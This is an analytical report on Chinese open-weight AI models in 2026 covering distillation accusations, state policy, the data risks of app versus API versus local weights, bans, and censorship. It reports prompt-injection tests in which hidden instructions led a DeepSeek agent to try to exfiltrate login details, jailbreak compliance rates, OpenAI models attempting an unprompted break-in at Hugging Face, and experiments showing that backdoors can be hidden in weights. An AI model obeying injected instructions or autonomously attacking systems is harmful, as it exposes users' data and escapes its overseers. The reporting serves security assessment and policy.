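In the best-known case of suspected misuse, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions over a few days in late September and early October 2026. According to press reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used an open-source security-testing tool from China that ran on a DeepSeek model. The committees present the breaches as an early warning.

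The case is serious, but by itself it is weak evidence of the effect of publishing weights. DeepSeek also sells access to its models through an API, and the attacker might have succeeded with another model or older tools. If the model was V4 Pro or an earlier one, it was well behind the best American models in AISI's tests. The case would then show that a mediocre model is enough when the user has some skill or the target has weak defences. To measure adversary uplift, investigators would need to know which steps the model performed and whether the attacker could have done them without it.

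In July 2026, closed models from OpenAI tried to break into Hugging Face without human direction. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Hugging Face repelled them partly with open-weight models.

### The accusation of distillation

In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made the broadest accusation so far. They say DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have collected billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, in breach of the American companies' terms and probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' AI development.

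The agencies say that Moonshot used data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 and from GPT-4o to train K2, that MiniMax used Claude and Gemini to improve M2, and that Z.ai had collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had already accused Moonshot of distilling Fable. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that the security company Graphistry had suggested in June that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios.

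The advisory lists Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month, before any of those four came out. The agencies may mean later updates to V3 and R1, but most of the models they list came too late to have been used in training the versions that alarmed investors in January 2025. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are also on the list, are old enough, and V3's web data did contain answers from OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek denies adding them deliberately. The advisory's list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models.

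The agencies infer the importance of distillation from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That shows how much the companies wanted the data, but not how much it improved their models. Ten billion tokens would be less than 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used to pretrain V3, but they would be a large amount for later training. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 800,000 examples, which would total 8 billion tokens even if each were 10,000 tokens long. Such data can be powerful. In DeepSeek's experiments with Qwen, training on R1's answers worked better than reinforcement learning. Distillation could therefore have contributed a great deal to how Chinese models reason and write code without supplying most of their knowledge.

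The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training figure misleading because it omits the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek never presented the figure as the full cost of development, but if the company did rely on the outputs of American models, its American competitors paid part of the cost of producing good training data.

### The Chinese reply

China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the distillation accusations after American officials threatened sanctions over Kimi K3. It said the charges "lack any actual evidence" and amount to a double standard, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The ministry added that many American companies have distilled Chinese models and that some multinationals regard distillation as normal practice in the industry. CSET points out that the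 ministry both denies the accusations and defends distillation as common in both countries.

DeepSeek invited developers to use R1's outputs, so American developers can use at least those openly. The ministry names no American company that has done so, but some probably have. Companies that sell closed models, by contrast, prohibit customers from using outputs to train competing models. This difference weakens the charge of a double standard but is irrelevant to the technical question of how much each side's models derive from the other's.

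The ministry also argues that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones for distillation to explain them. The short gap somewhat weakens the claim that Moonshot relied on Fable 5, because Moonshot had little time to use a new model's outputs in K3's main training. But DeepSeek pretrained V3 in less than two months on its 2,048 chips, and fine-tuning is much faster, so a company could add data from a new American model near the end of training. Older Claude and GPT models had also been available for much longer.

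### Telling copied progress from independent progress

One would expect a persistent lag of a few months whether Chinese companies were copying American models or doing their own research with fewer chips, so telling the two apart requires other evidence.

The Decoder suggests looking for signs of distillation in the skills a model lacks. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about cyberattacks, so a model trained on Claude's outputs would see plenty of ordinary programming but few attack programs. Kimi K3 fits this pattern, with strong general scores and weak results on ExploitBench. But building attacks is also one of the hardest skills for any model, and one that hadn't been trained for it would show the same weakness. Kratsios has also alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips despite the export controls. If so, better hardware would explain some of K3's quality.

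GLM-5.3 is harder to explain by distillation alone. It more than doubled its predecessor's ability to develop attack code, a skill that American services try not to provide. Mythos Preview, the first model with that skill, was never on general sale. Z.ai says GLM-5.3 learned through practice, which is plausible because a program can check whether an attack works, just as DeepSeek's software checked R1-Zero's answers in mathematics. General programming skill probably helped too, and some of that may have come from GPT-5.5 and Claude. Still, if distillation were the only source of progress, Chinese models should have fallen furthest behind in the skills American companies withheld, but Z.ai caught up quickly in this one.

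The efficiency methods that DeepSeek and Moonshot have published are further evidence of independent work. Training on another model's answers can teach a model to reason in a similar way, but it doesn't show engineers how to design latent attention or keep the Muon optimizer stable.

The most convincing test would be to train the same model twice, once with the disputed data and once without. DeepSeek came close to this on a small scale when it repeated the R1-Zero experiment on an older Alibaba model. Nobody has published such a comparison for a model the size of K3 or GLM-5.3, and only their developers could easily run one.

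American companies hold the other half of the evidence in records that could show what Chinese developers asked for, when they asked and how much they received. Investigators could then compare those dates with each model's training and check whether the model improved most in the skills the requests covered. New private tests such as PortBench would help separate general ability from answers learned for familiar benchmarks, although a model can also acquire general ability through distillation. Over the longer term, investigators could see whether the lag grows when American companies become better at preventing distillation, while allowing for changes in China's chip supply.

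## What does the Chinese state want from open models?

The Chinese government has promoted open source since before large language models existed. It first wanted to make China less dependent on foreign software, and later also sought influence abroad. Its main policy documents encourage companies to publish their work but don't order them to release model weights. The funding and release dates of the main developers suggest that companies chose open release for their own reasons, and that the state gave it a much larger place in its policies after DeepSeek's success in January 2025. This evidence fits less well with the view of two committees of the US House of Representatives, which see open release as a deliberate plan to make other countries dependent on China.

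### Open source before the AI boom

In 2016, China's industry ministry called for a collaborative open-source software ecosystem, according to a timeline by MERICS (2021), a German research institute that studies China. In 2017, the government made openness one of four basic principles in its national AI plan. Meinhardt and colleagues write that it hoped to combine the strengths of companies, universities and public bodies. There were no large language models to share at the time, although *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) describes the principle as open-weight sharing.

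Open source became more urgent as relations with the United States worsened. Cheung (2024), in *Open-Source Technology and PRC National Strategy*, traces the change to 2020, when concern grew in China about relying on Western platforms. That June, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and others founded the OpenAtom Foundation, whose best-known projects are two operating systems from Huawei. The foundation is officially non-governmental, but it has a Communist Party branch that answers to a body under the industry ministry. In 2022 it told the government that one of its aims was to increase Chinese companies' "global discourse power" in open-source governance.

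The 14th Five-Year Plan, which China's parliament passed in March 2021, was the first five-year plan to mention open source. *International Experience and Reflections on Promoting Open Source and Open Access* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2024) quotes the passage, in which the government promises to support open-source communities and improve the law on open-source intellectual property, and encourages companies to open up their software code, hardware designs and application services. Later that year, the industry ministry set a goal of building "two or three open source communities with international influence", according to TechRadar's *China set to embrace open source in new software push*.

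The House committees cite a similar phrase from a 2025 policy as evidence of a strategy for AI. The 2021 goal shows that the ambition is real and long-standing, and that officials first applied it to ordinary software, before Chinese companies had strong language models to give away.

### The policies of 2025 and 2026

China presented the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July. The plan calls for cross-border open-source communities, safety guidelines for them, and help for poorer countries with computing and other infrastructure. It is an appeal to "all parties" and creates no obligations, even for China. It supports the open flow only of "non-sensitive" technology and doesn't define that term, so Beijing can decide later what to hold back.

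A month later, China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called "AI Plus". This policy carries more weight because it instructs ministries and local governments to support open-source AI communities and create ways to assess and reward contributions. The State Council also encourages universities to give students course credit for open-source work and to recognise it when they evaluate staff. It wants China to develop "internationally influential open-source projects", calls AI an "international public good", and promises to help developing countries build AI capabilities.

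AI Plus mainly aims to get the Chinese economy to use AI. The State Council wants new smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, but it sets no numerical target for open source. Free models help spread the use of AI because a factory or hospital can adapt one without paying for a licence. The State Council also promises more public money and "patient capital" for AI, without requiring the recipients to publish anything. A follow-up policy for industry, which CSET translated as *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, goes further on open source and calls for a "globally leading" ecosystem.

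The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, contains only a brief domestic commitment to strengthen the open-source ecosystem and the arrangements that support it. Its section on AI models covers more efficient training, agents and general AI, but not whether developers should publish their models. The plan is more specific about foreign policy, with the government promising to speed up the growth of open-source technology and communities worldwide and to promote a World AI Cooperation Organization.

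### Open models in Chinese diplomacy

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Laos and Indonesia, signed the new organisation's founding agreement in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Eight more joined shortly afterwards. Most members are in Asia, Africa and Latin America. Caixin Global (2026) notes that the organisation is independent of the United Nations, although the State Council had called the UN the "primary channel" for governing AI a year earlier. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* reports that at its launch the organisation had a headquarters in Shanghai but was still settling its leadership and rules. It is therefore too early to judge whether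 it will do much to spread Chinese models.

President Xi opened the World AI Conference the next day, attending for the first time since it began in 2018. He warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices". Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 the same day. According to Lim and Wen (2026), in *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world*, Chinese state media contrast China's openness with American technology controls, which the outlets call an attempt to build an "AI Iron Curtain". Lim and Wen think the split between open Chinese models and closed American ones was "not necessarily by geopolitical design", though it suits Xi's message.

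Beijing has made several offers to developing countries. In September 2024 it announced a foreign ministry programme to share open-weight models, expertise and digital infrastructure with them, according to Osaji. At the 2026 conference it offered 5,000 training places, which Tsinghua CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026) lists among the main results. China's planning agency and other departments published a plan for international cooperation on data, computing power, open source and training. China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that the plan encourages countries to build open-source AI communities together. The training places are the most specific of these offers and the easiest for outsiders to check.

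A government can offer open weights cheaply because the developer has already paid for the training and each extra copy costs almost nothing. But a country also needs computers to run a large model, and Chinese companies sell access to those. Huawei, for example, has marketed DeepSeek's models as part of its cloud services in South Africa and elsewhere in sub-Saharan Africa.

The clearest national deployment is in Singapore, whose national AI programme chose Alibaba's Qwen3 as the basis for its flagship language model. Meinhardt and colleagues discuss this as a commercial success for Alibaba that could bring it cloud customers across Southeast Asia. Singapore is rich and can afford American models, so Chinese development aid probably doesn't explain the choice. Qwen3 supports 119 languages, an obvious advantage in such a multilingual region. The case suggests that a Chinese model can become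 part of another country's public infrastructure without much help from Chinese diplomats.

### The case that the state planned it

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party call open-weight release a deliberate Chinese strategy to expand global dependence. They quote the State Council's policy and researchers at a state academy who describe an approach that combines "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". They add that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help leading Chinese developers bear heavy losses. In their view, companies are beginning to make money from the dependence they have created, for instance by requiring large commercial users to negotiate separate licences.

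The researchers' statements are the most direct evidence of an intention to create dependence. They show that people in state institutions think about creating it, but researchers at an academy don't decide what DeepSeek or Moonshot releases. The financial evidence is ambiguous. Start-ups in many countries lose money while they build a customer base, and a company that needs revenue would tighten its licence whether or not the government wanted it to.

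Luong, writing for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, supports part of this view. The paper describes Chinese policy as "State-Directed Open AI" and reports that governments in Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have invested millions in open-source AI. However, it presents Beijing's main aim as spreading the use of AI while minimizing China's own reliance on foreign technology. Luong also calls it an open question whether China prefers openness or turned to it out of necessity because American export controls limit its access to chips.

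Luong finds that state support coincided with a rapid increase in Chinese open models. In a database kept by the research group Epoch AI, the total rose from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025, while the American total rose from 213 to 622. But this growth also followed the release of ChatGPT, and many Chinese laboratories could build their early models on Meta's Llama, so the Chinese total would probably have risen steeply without state money too.

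The subsidies Luong describes are also only loosely connected to openness. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' electricity bills by up to half, and Beijing helps users pay for access to models. Both subsidies make AI cheaper, but a company could benefit from them while keeping its weights private.

### The case that companies chose it

Chinese developers had good commercial reasons to publish their models. Luong notes that a popular open model quickly makes a new company known, which helps it recruit, raise money and find customers. One example is MiniMax, whose shares doubled on their first day of trading in Hong Kong in January 2026. Meinhardt and colleagues add that researchers gain credibility in the international AI community by releasing their models. Once some companies released models under permissive licences, their competitors came under pressure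 to do the same.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave similar reasons in an interview with a Chinese business publication in July 2024, before his company was widely known abroad. He said that open source was more a cultural act than a commercial one, and that it earned respect and helped attract talented people. He also thought a closed model would give a company only a temporary advantage. Liang had a patriotic motive too, since he wanted China to contribute to technology instead of only benefiting from other countries' work, but he presented this as his own conviction rather than a government instruction.

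DeepSeek's funding supports Liang's account, since it came from the company's parent hedge fund, with apparently little or none from the state. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, Premier Li Qiang invited Liang to a high-level symposium only after V3 had attracted attention among AI researchers. By March 2025, at least 72 local government agencies in China had integrated DeepSeek's models. The best-known case of Chinese open release therefore seems to have begun without the state, which embraced it later.

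Z.ai, which has both state and private investors, is a better example for the House committees. Meinhardt and colleagues cite a March 2025 Reuters report that the company had raised $257 million in state-backed funding. Z.ai had already published GLM-4 in June 2024, so that money can't have persuaded it to start releasing models, though it probably helped the company keep developing them. DeepSeek and Z.ai were financed in very different ways, yet both published their 2025 flagship models under the MIT License, so state money is a poor guide to whether a Chinese company will release its weights.

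Baidu provides the strongest evidence against central direction. The company helped found OpenAtom and ran Apollo, an open-source project for self-driving vehicles, but for years it defended closed language models. If the government had required openness in AI, one of China's largest technology companies could hardly have opposed it so publicly. Baidu changed course only after DeepSeek's success, releasing the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025. Baidu's chief executive said opening the technology would help it spread faster, according to Quartz. Competition from free models also put pressure on the company, and official praise for DeepSeek may have added to it.

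The dates also support the companies' account. In Epoch AI's database, Chinese open models began to outnumber closed ones in 2023, two years before AI Plus. The earlier plans encouraged open source in general terms, and companies could follow them without publishing a language model, as Baidu did. Before R1, the government promoted open-source AI in a governance initiative of October 2023, which Meinhardt and colleagues describe, and in the 2024 programme for developing countries, but both were addressed mainly to other countries. AI Plus, with its detailed measures for open-source AI at home, came only after R1 had shown how much international attention an open Chinese model could attract.

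For decades the Chinese state has paid for the education and research that trained engineers at DeepSeek and its competitors, and it has supported the construction of data centres. Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that the government has helped open models mainly by creating good conditions for them, and less by subsidising their developers, although some local governments now offer support specifically for open-source work.

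Since 2025 the state has also had more reason to influence what companies release. It has promised open technology to dozens of governments, so a company that stopped publishing its models would weaken China's diplomacy. But the authorities have also reportedly restricted foreign travel by some DeepSeek executives and discussed limiting overseas access to the most advanced models. Chinese companies may have decided on their own to release models openly, but they can continue only as long as the government allows it.

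## How do the risks of a Chinese app, a hosted service and downloaded weights differ, and what have governments done?

Anyone who uses DeepSeek's app or API sends data to the company in China. Running the same model on an American cloud or on one's own computers avoids this, but any flaws in the model remain. Regulators in Europe and South Korea have acted mainly against the app, while the US government has ordered its civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek in every form. American businesses can still use Chinese models, though officials in Washington have been debating since July 2026 whether to restrict this.

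### Four ways to use the same model

Suppose a hospital wants a DeepSeek model to summarise patients' notes. A doctor could paste the notes into DeepSeek's app, or the hospital's software could send them to DeepSeek's API. The hospital could also rent the model from a Western cloud company that runs its own copy of the weights, or download the weights and run them itself.

| | DeepSeek's app | DeepSeek's API | Western cloud | Hospital's own machines |
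|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the notes | DeepSeek, in China | DeepSeek, in China | The cloud company | Nobody outside the hospital |
| Which law applies | Chinese law for the contract; local privacy law, which is hard to enforce against DeepSeek | The same, but local authorities can also hold the hospital responsible | The law named in the cloud contract; local privacy law | Local privacy law; the model's licence |
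| Who can change or cut off the service | DeepSeek | DeepSeek | The cloud company | The hospital |
| Main remaining risks | Access by Chinese authorities; leaks; flaws in the app; the model's own behaviour | Access by Chinese authorities; leaks; the model's own behaviour | Leaks from the cloud company; the model's own behaviour | Unsafe code or altered copies; no automatic updates; the model's own behaviour |

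The app is the worst choice for this purpose. DeepSeek (2026) states in its privacy policy that it stores personal data in China and may share it with public authorities. It also tells users not to submit sensitive information, including health information, so the doctor would be ignoring DeepSeek's instructions.

Mainland Chinese law governs DeepSeek's terms of use, which the company updated in March (DeepSeek, 2026), and either side can sue in the courts where the company is registered. As far as the law allows, DeepSeek limits its liability to $100 or what the customer paid over the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. It may use de-identified inputs to improve its technology unless the user switches this off. Removing names from clinical notes doesn't always make them anonymous, because a rare diagnosis and a date can identify a patient.

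The API sends the notes to the same company. DeepSeek's *DSeek Open Platform Terms of Service* (2026) supplements the general terms for developers. *Does DeepSeek Train on API Data?*, a blog post by cncsmonster, compared the two documents and found that the API terms neither mention training on customers' inputs nor offer an opt-out. The general terms define DeepSeek's services as including the API, so their permission to use de-identified inputs probably applies there too. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all promise not to train on inputs to their paid APIs.

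A hospital could also use DeepSeek's API without knowing it. DeepSeek lets developers build its models into their own products and processes whatever users type into those products. It leaves developers to tell users how the products handle their data. If an American company sold the hospital a note-taking tool built on the API without mentioning DeepSeek, patients' notes would go to China even though nobody at the hospital had a DeepSeek account.

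When a Western cloud company hosts DeepSeek's model, DeepSeek receives no user data and cannot alter the model. The privacy risks are much like those of using an American closed model. An American hospital would need a contract binding the cloud company to federal health privacy rules, as it would with any outside firm handling patient records. The cloud company could still stop offering the model, but the hospital could move to another host because the weights are public. Chinese developers keep some influence over hosts through licences such as Kimi K3's.

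Running the weights on its own machines gives the hospital the most control but requires expensive hardware. At one byte per weight, DeepSeek's V3 needs 671 GB of memory for the weights alone, or at least nine chips with 80 GB each. One of the smaller models distilled from R1 would fit on a single good graphics card, though its summaries would probably be worse. The hospital would also be responsible for its own security, and a badly configured server can leak notes regardless of who made the model.

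### What can go wrong after a download

Weights cannot contact China by themselves, because the software that runs them controls whether the model can reach the internet. Christakis, in *DeepSeek and the China data question*, concludes that running DeepSeek's model locally removes the risk that Chinese authorities will demand the data from the company, but not the security flaws in the model.

One such flaw is that text the model reads can mislead it. In 2025 CAISI tested DeepSeek's models as agents and hid malicious instructions in the material they had to process. R1-0528, the DeepSeek model that resisted best, tried to send users' login details to an attacker in 37% of cases, compared with an average of 4% for the leading American models. CAISI ran the downloaded weights itself, so DeepSeek's servers did not affect the result.

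A referral letter sent to the hospital could contain hidden instructions to forward other patients' notes. The model could do so whichever of the four routes the hospital used, but only if it could send messages or open files. A hospital that uses the model only to summarise text can withhold those abilities, which protects patients better than relying on the model to resist the instructions. Newer models may also resist them better than R1-0528, which is more than a year old.

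CAISI also found that when testers used well-known tricks to get around safeguards, DeepSeek's models obeyed 94% to 100% of openly malicious requests, compared with 5% to 12% for American models. This weakness matters more for a public chatbot than for a summarising tool that only hospital staff can use.

The code that comes with a model is easier to inspect. According to Christakis, the security company HiddenLayer pointed out that R1's official settings required users to allow Python code supplied with the model to run. Such code could do anything the user's own programs can, including copying files. The hospital can avoid running it by using independent software such as vLLM, whose code many outsiders review.

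Derivatives carry a greater risk than the official files. Protect AI, another security company, found no vulnerabilities in the R1 weights that DeepSeek uploaded to Hugging Face, but it did find versions altered by other people that could run arbitrary code when loaded. A search for R1 on Hugging Face returns more than 1,000 derivatives, so a hospital that wants a smaller or medically trained version has to check who made it. The hospital is also responsible for updates, because DeepSeek cannot secretly change or repair a downloaded copy.

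### Regulators and the DeepSeek app

Researchers found serious security problems soon after DeepSeek's app became popular. In January 2025 the security company Wiz discovered a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open. It contained more than a million lines of chat histories and secret access keys. Virginia's governor cited studies that found that the company sent data without encryption, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek*. The US Department of Homeland Security later cited an analysis of the iPhone app that found several critical vulnerabilities. These findings are good evidence that security was poor in early 2025, but weaker evidence about the app today.

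Italy's data protection authority banned DeepSeek's service within 72 hours, and the ban was still in force a year later. Authorities in 13 European jurisdictions opened investigations, while others, including those of Lithuania and the Netherlands, advised people not to enter personal data. DeepSeek at first claimed that European law did not apply to it. It appointed an EU representative, as the law requires, only in late May 2025, after the Greek authority took action.

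The Berlin data protection commissioner argued that DeepSeek was unlawfully transferring personal data to China, and asked Apple and Google to remove the app from their stores. Both declined. Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, thinks the commissioner relied on the wrong rules. The EU's restrictions on transfers apply when an organisation sends personal data to a recipient outside the EU. DeepSeek collects data directly from its users, and European regulators' guidelines exclude direct collection from those restrictions. DeepSeek must still follow the EU's other privacy rules, including those that require it to keep the data secure and have a lawful reason to use it.

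On this reasoning, a European hospital using the API would be in a worse legal position than a private citizen using the app. The hospital would itself be sending patients' data to a company in China, so the transfer rules would apply to it. The authorities could also enforce those rules much more easily against a local hospital than against DeepSeek.

DeepSeek has made more concessions in South Korea than in Europe. South Korea's privacy regulator had previously ordered companies to destroy AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data. DeepSeek admitted its failures there, voluntarily suspended its service, and resumed it within ten weeks. It also let users opt out of having their data used for training and stopped sending data to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, another Chinese company. It still stores European users' data in China.

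Christakis reports that DeepSeek's downloads rose by 960% while regulators were most active, and that it has 89% of the market in China. The rise shows that Western regulators could not stop the app from spreading elsewhere, but it does not show whether they reduced its use in their own countries. The European and Korean measures concerned data that DeepSeek collected, so they have little bearing on a hospital that runs the weights itself.

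### Bans on government use

American states acted within weeks of R1's release, with governors leading the response in Texas, New York and Virginia. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) describes an order that bars state employees from downloading or using DeepSeek's AI on government devices. The order also covers contractors using state equipment and anyone on a state wireless network. Legislators in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills that would also ban other Chinese models from state devices.

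In December 2025, Congress banned DeepSeek from national security systems used by intelligence agencies. The Department of Homeland Security extended the ban to federal civilian agencies in an order dated 24 July 2026, which it did not publish until 20 October. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove any they already have, together with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations".

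The department issued the order under a 2018 law on the security of government suppliers. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains that a federal council reviews suppliers that may endanger national security and recommends which to exclude. Homeland Security then decides for civilian agencies, while the defence and intelligence authorities decide for their own. Moonshot's unveiling of Kimi K3 a week earlier is unlikely to have prompted the order, because the council had to review DeepSeek first.

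Most of the department's reasons concern DeepSeek's own services. Its servers are in China, where the government has broad legal powers to access company systems, and officials' prompts could reveal useful intelligence about Americans or government programmes. These reasons don't apply to a copy running on an agency's own computers. For such copies, the department warns only that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". Protect AI's finding on R1 is some evidence against malware in the official weights, though it doesn't cover later models. The concern about vulnerabilities has stronger support, from CAISI's hijacking tests.

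Agencies can ask for an exception within 60 days if removal would affect critical work, and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, decides whether to grant it. If the 60 days are counted from the date of the order, they ended on 22 September, four weeks before publication. The notice doesn't include instructions for counting them.

The ban on third-party products will be the hardest part of the order to enforce. Woollacott (2026), in *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, reports that the ban covers any technology built with the help of DeepSeek's models and applies to federal contractors and subcontractors. Read literally, it could include a program whose developers used DeepSeek to write some of the code. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, considers such uses difficult to track. The order does not apply to private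 computers or personal use.

| Measure | Who must comply | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Italy's ban (2025) | DeepSeek | The chatbot service |
| Virginia's order (2025) | State employees, contractors and users of state networks | Downloading or using DeepSeek's AI on state equipment or networks |
| Homeland Security order (2026) | Federal civilian agencies and their contractors | DeepSeek by all four routes, including inside other products |
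| Senate bill S.765 | Federal executive agencies | The DeepSeek app, and successor apps or services from its parent company |
| No Adversarial AI Act (bill) | Federal agencies | All models from foreign adversaries, by any route |

The two bills differ in scope. The Senate bill defines its target as an application or service, so it would clearly cover the app but may not cover weights that an agency downloads (Congress Docket, *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*). John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, sponsors the broader bill. He welcomed the order and said the bill would build on it by banning all foreign adversaries' models from federal systems (Select Committee on the CCP, *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems*, 2026).

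That would close a gap, since the Homeland Security order names only DeepSeek and its affiliates. A federal veterans' hospital must now remove DeepSeek's models, but the order doesn't stop it from replacing them with Qwen or Kimi. If the danger comes from Chinese law or from how Chinese companies train their models, there is little reason to single out DeepSeek. A private hospital with no federal contracts can use any of these models, as long as it follows health privacy law.

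### Should the restrictions go further?

Moonshot's Kimi K3 made this question urgent. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) listed restricting Chinese open-weight models in the United States among three difficult decisions facing the US government in July 2026. After accusing Moonshot of distillation, which the company denies, officials suggested several ways to limit access. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* lists a national emergency declaration to restrict commercial dealings, disclosure rules, and warnings from intelligence agencies and financial regulators. Officials also suggested using export controls, which normally limit what American companies sell abroad, to limit what those companies could obtain from China.

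The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee make the fullest case for restriction. They argue that renamed models are hard to trace inside other companies' products, and warn that replacing them could take months. They also say Washington reacted too late to Huawei's network equipment and to Chinese drones. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, that companies and utilities would always neglect security to save money at the start, which implies that the market won't solve the problem.

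Hidden origin is a real problem for a hospital because it cannot assess a model it doesn't know it is using. But the committees' argument does not distinguish clearly enough between a Chinese company's hosted service and downloaded weights run elsewhere. A note-taking tool that calls DeepSeek's API sends the hospital's notes to China. That is much more serious for patients than a tool whose maker runs Qwen on American servers, which doesn't send the notes to China, though the hospital should still want to know about it. A rule based only on a model's country of origin would treat the two tools alike.

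The committees made 12 recommendations in November 2026. They want a standard for where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the AI components in a product. They would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The government would test Chinese models systematically. The bill of materials would help the hospital most if it named the company running each model and the location of its servers, as well as the model's developer. It would be useful whether or not Congress later banned anything.

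American AI companies have opposed a broad ban. In the summer of 2026, 179 of them signed a letter urging the administration not to restrict Chinese open-weight models, and OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon joined later. They asked for continued access to open models "already available worldwide", with "proportionate safeguards", and emphasized protecting open models in general more than defending Chinese ones. According to CSET, China's Ministry of Commerce cited opposition from nearly 200 American start-ups when it protested against sanctions.

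Many of the signatories save money by using Chinese models, so their opposition isn't surprising. The support of OpenAI and Google is more telling because cheap Chinese models compete with their closed ones, though both also publish open models and could suffer if Washington began restricting open release. Anthropic did not sign. It opposes a blanket ban on open weights but supports measures against Chinese companies that distill American models. Just Security suspects those measures would lead to a ban on Chinese models in practice.

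Just Security proposes regulating all sufficiently capable models the same way. Independent testers would check whether each one could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or escape human control, and a model that failed could not enter the American market. Companies that believe a competitor has stolen their intellectual property could ask the International Trade Commission to block infringing imports. China would have little basis to object in principle, since it requires companies to submit AI models for official review before offering them to the public in China.

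Just Security uses Hugging Face's response to the break-in by OpenAI's models in July 2026 to illustrate the harm a ban could do. Hugging Face first asked an American closed model to analyse the attack, but the model's safeguards wrongly flagged the request as hacking and blocked it. Hugging Face then did the analysis with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, running on its own computers. The episode is a good argument for making capable open models available to defenders, but a weaker one for Chinese models in particular, because an American open model of similar ability might have worked just as well.

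Testing would give the US government a better reason to exclude a model than its country of origin, but once the weights are public, the exclusion would be as hard to enforce as a ban. GLM-5.3 might well fail a test of whether it helps with cyberattacks, given its results so far. The government could then forbid American cloud companies to host it and hospitals and other businesses to use it, but a criminal with a downloaded copy would have little reason to obey.

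## Can censorship or a backdoor be built into downloaded weights?

Users who run a Chinese model on their own computers keep their data there, but the weights still contain whatever the developer trained into them. Researchers have measured political censorship in downloaded copies of Chinese models. Retraining can remove most of it but sometimes makes the model less accurate. Experiments have also shown that a developer could hide a backdoor in a model, which is behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a deliberate backdoor in a major Chinese release, though current tests could miss one.

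### Filters and training

A company can restrict a chatbot with a filter, a separate program that blocks certain questions or deletes answers. The filter stays on the company's servers, so people who download the weights don't get it. The company can also train the model itself to refuse a question or to give the official view, and then every copy of the weights behaves that way.

Chinese law gives companies reason to do both. Rules in force since August 2023 require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image. Pan and Xu (2026) explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that a service able to influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it opens to the public. In 2024, 238 services completed this registration.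 For the assessment, a technical standard from the same year requires a service to refuse at least 95% of forbidden test questions but no more than 5% of acceptable ones. The 5% limit discourages companies from blocking politics altogether.

The rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China, not the publication of weights. But if a company publishes the model it uses in its Chinese app, it also publishes any restrictions it trained into that model.

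Testing a chatbot can't show where its restrictions come from. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested five Chinese chatbots on 10 false claims that pro-Beijing sources had spread in 2025. In English, the chatbots repeated the claims 40% of the time. The cause could be their training, filters or web pages they had looked up.

Comparing a website with a downloaded copy of its model is more informative. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) put 10,030 politically sensitive questions to QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. The downloaded copy clearly refused only 13, but the version on Alibaba's website was much stricter, so most of QwQ's censorship came from the service. DeepSeek's R1 gave very different results.

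### What researchers found in the weights

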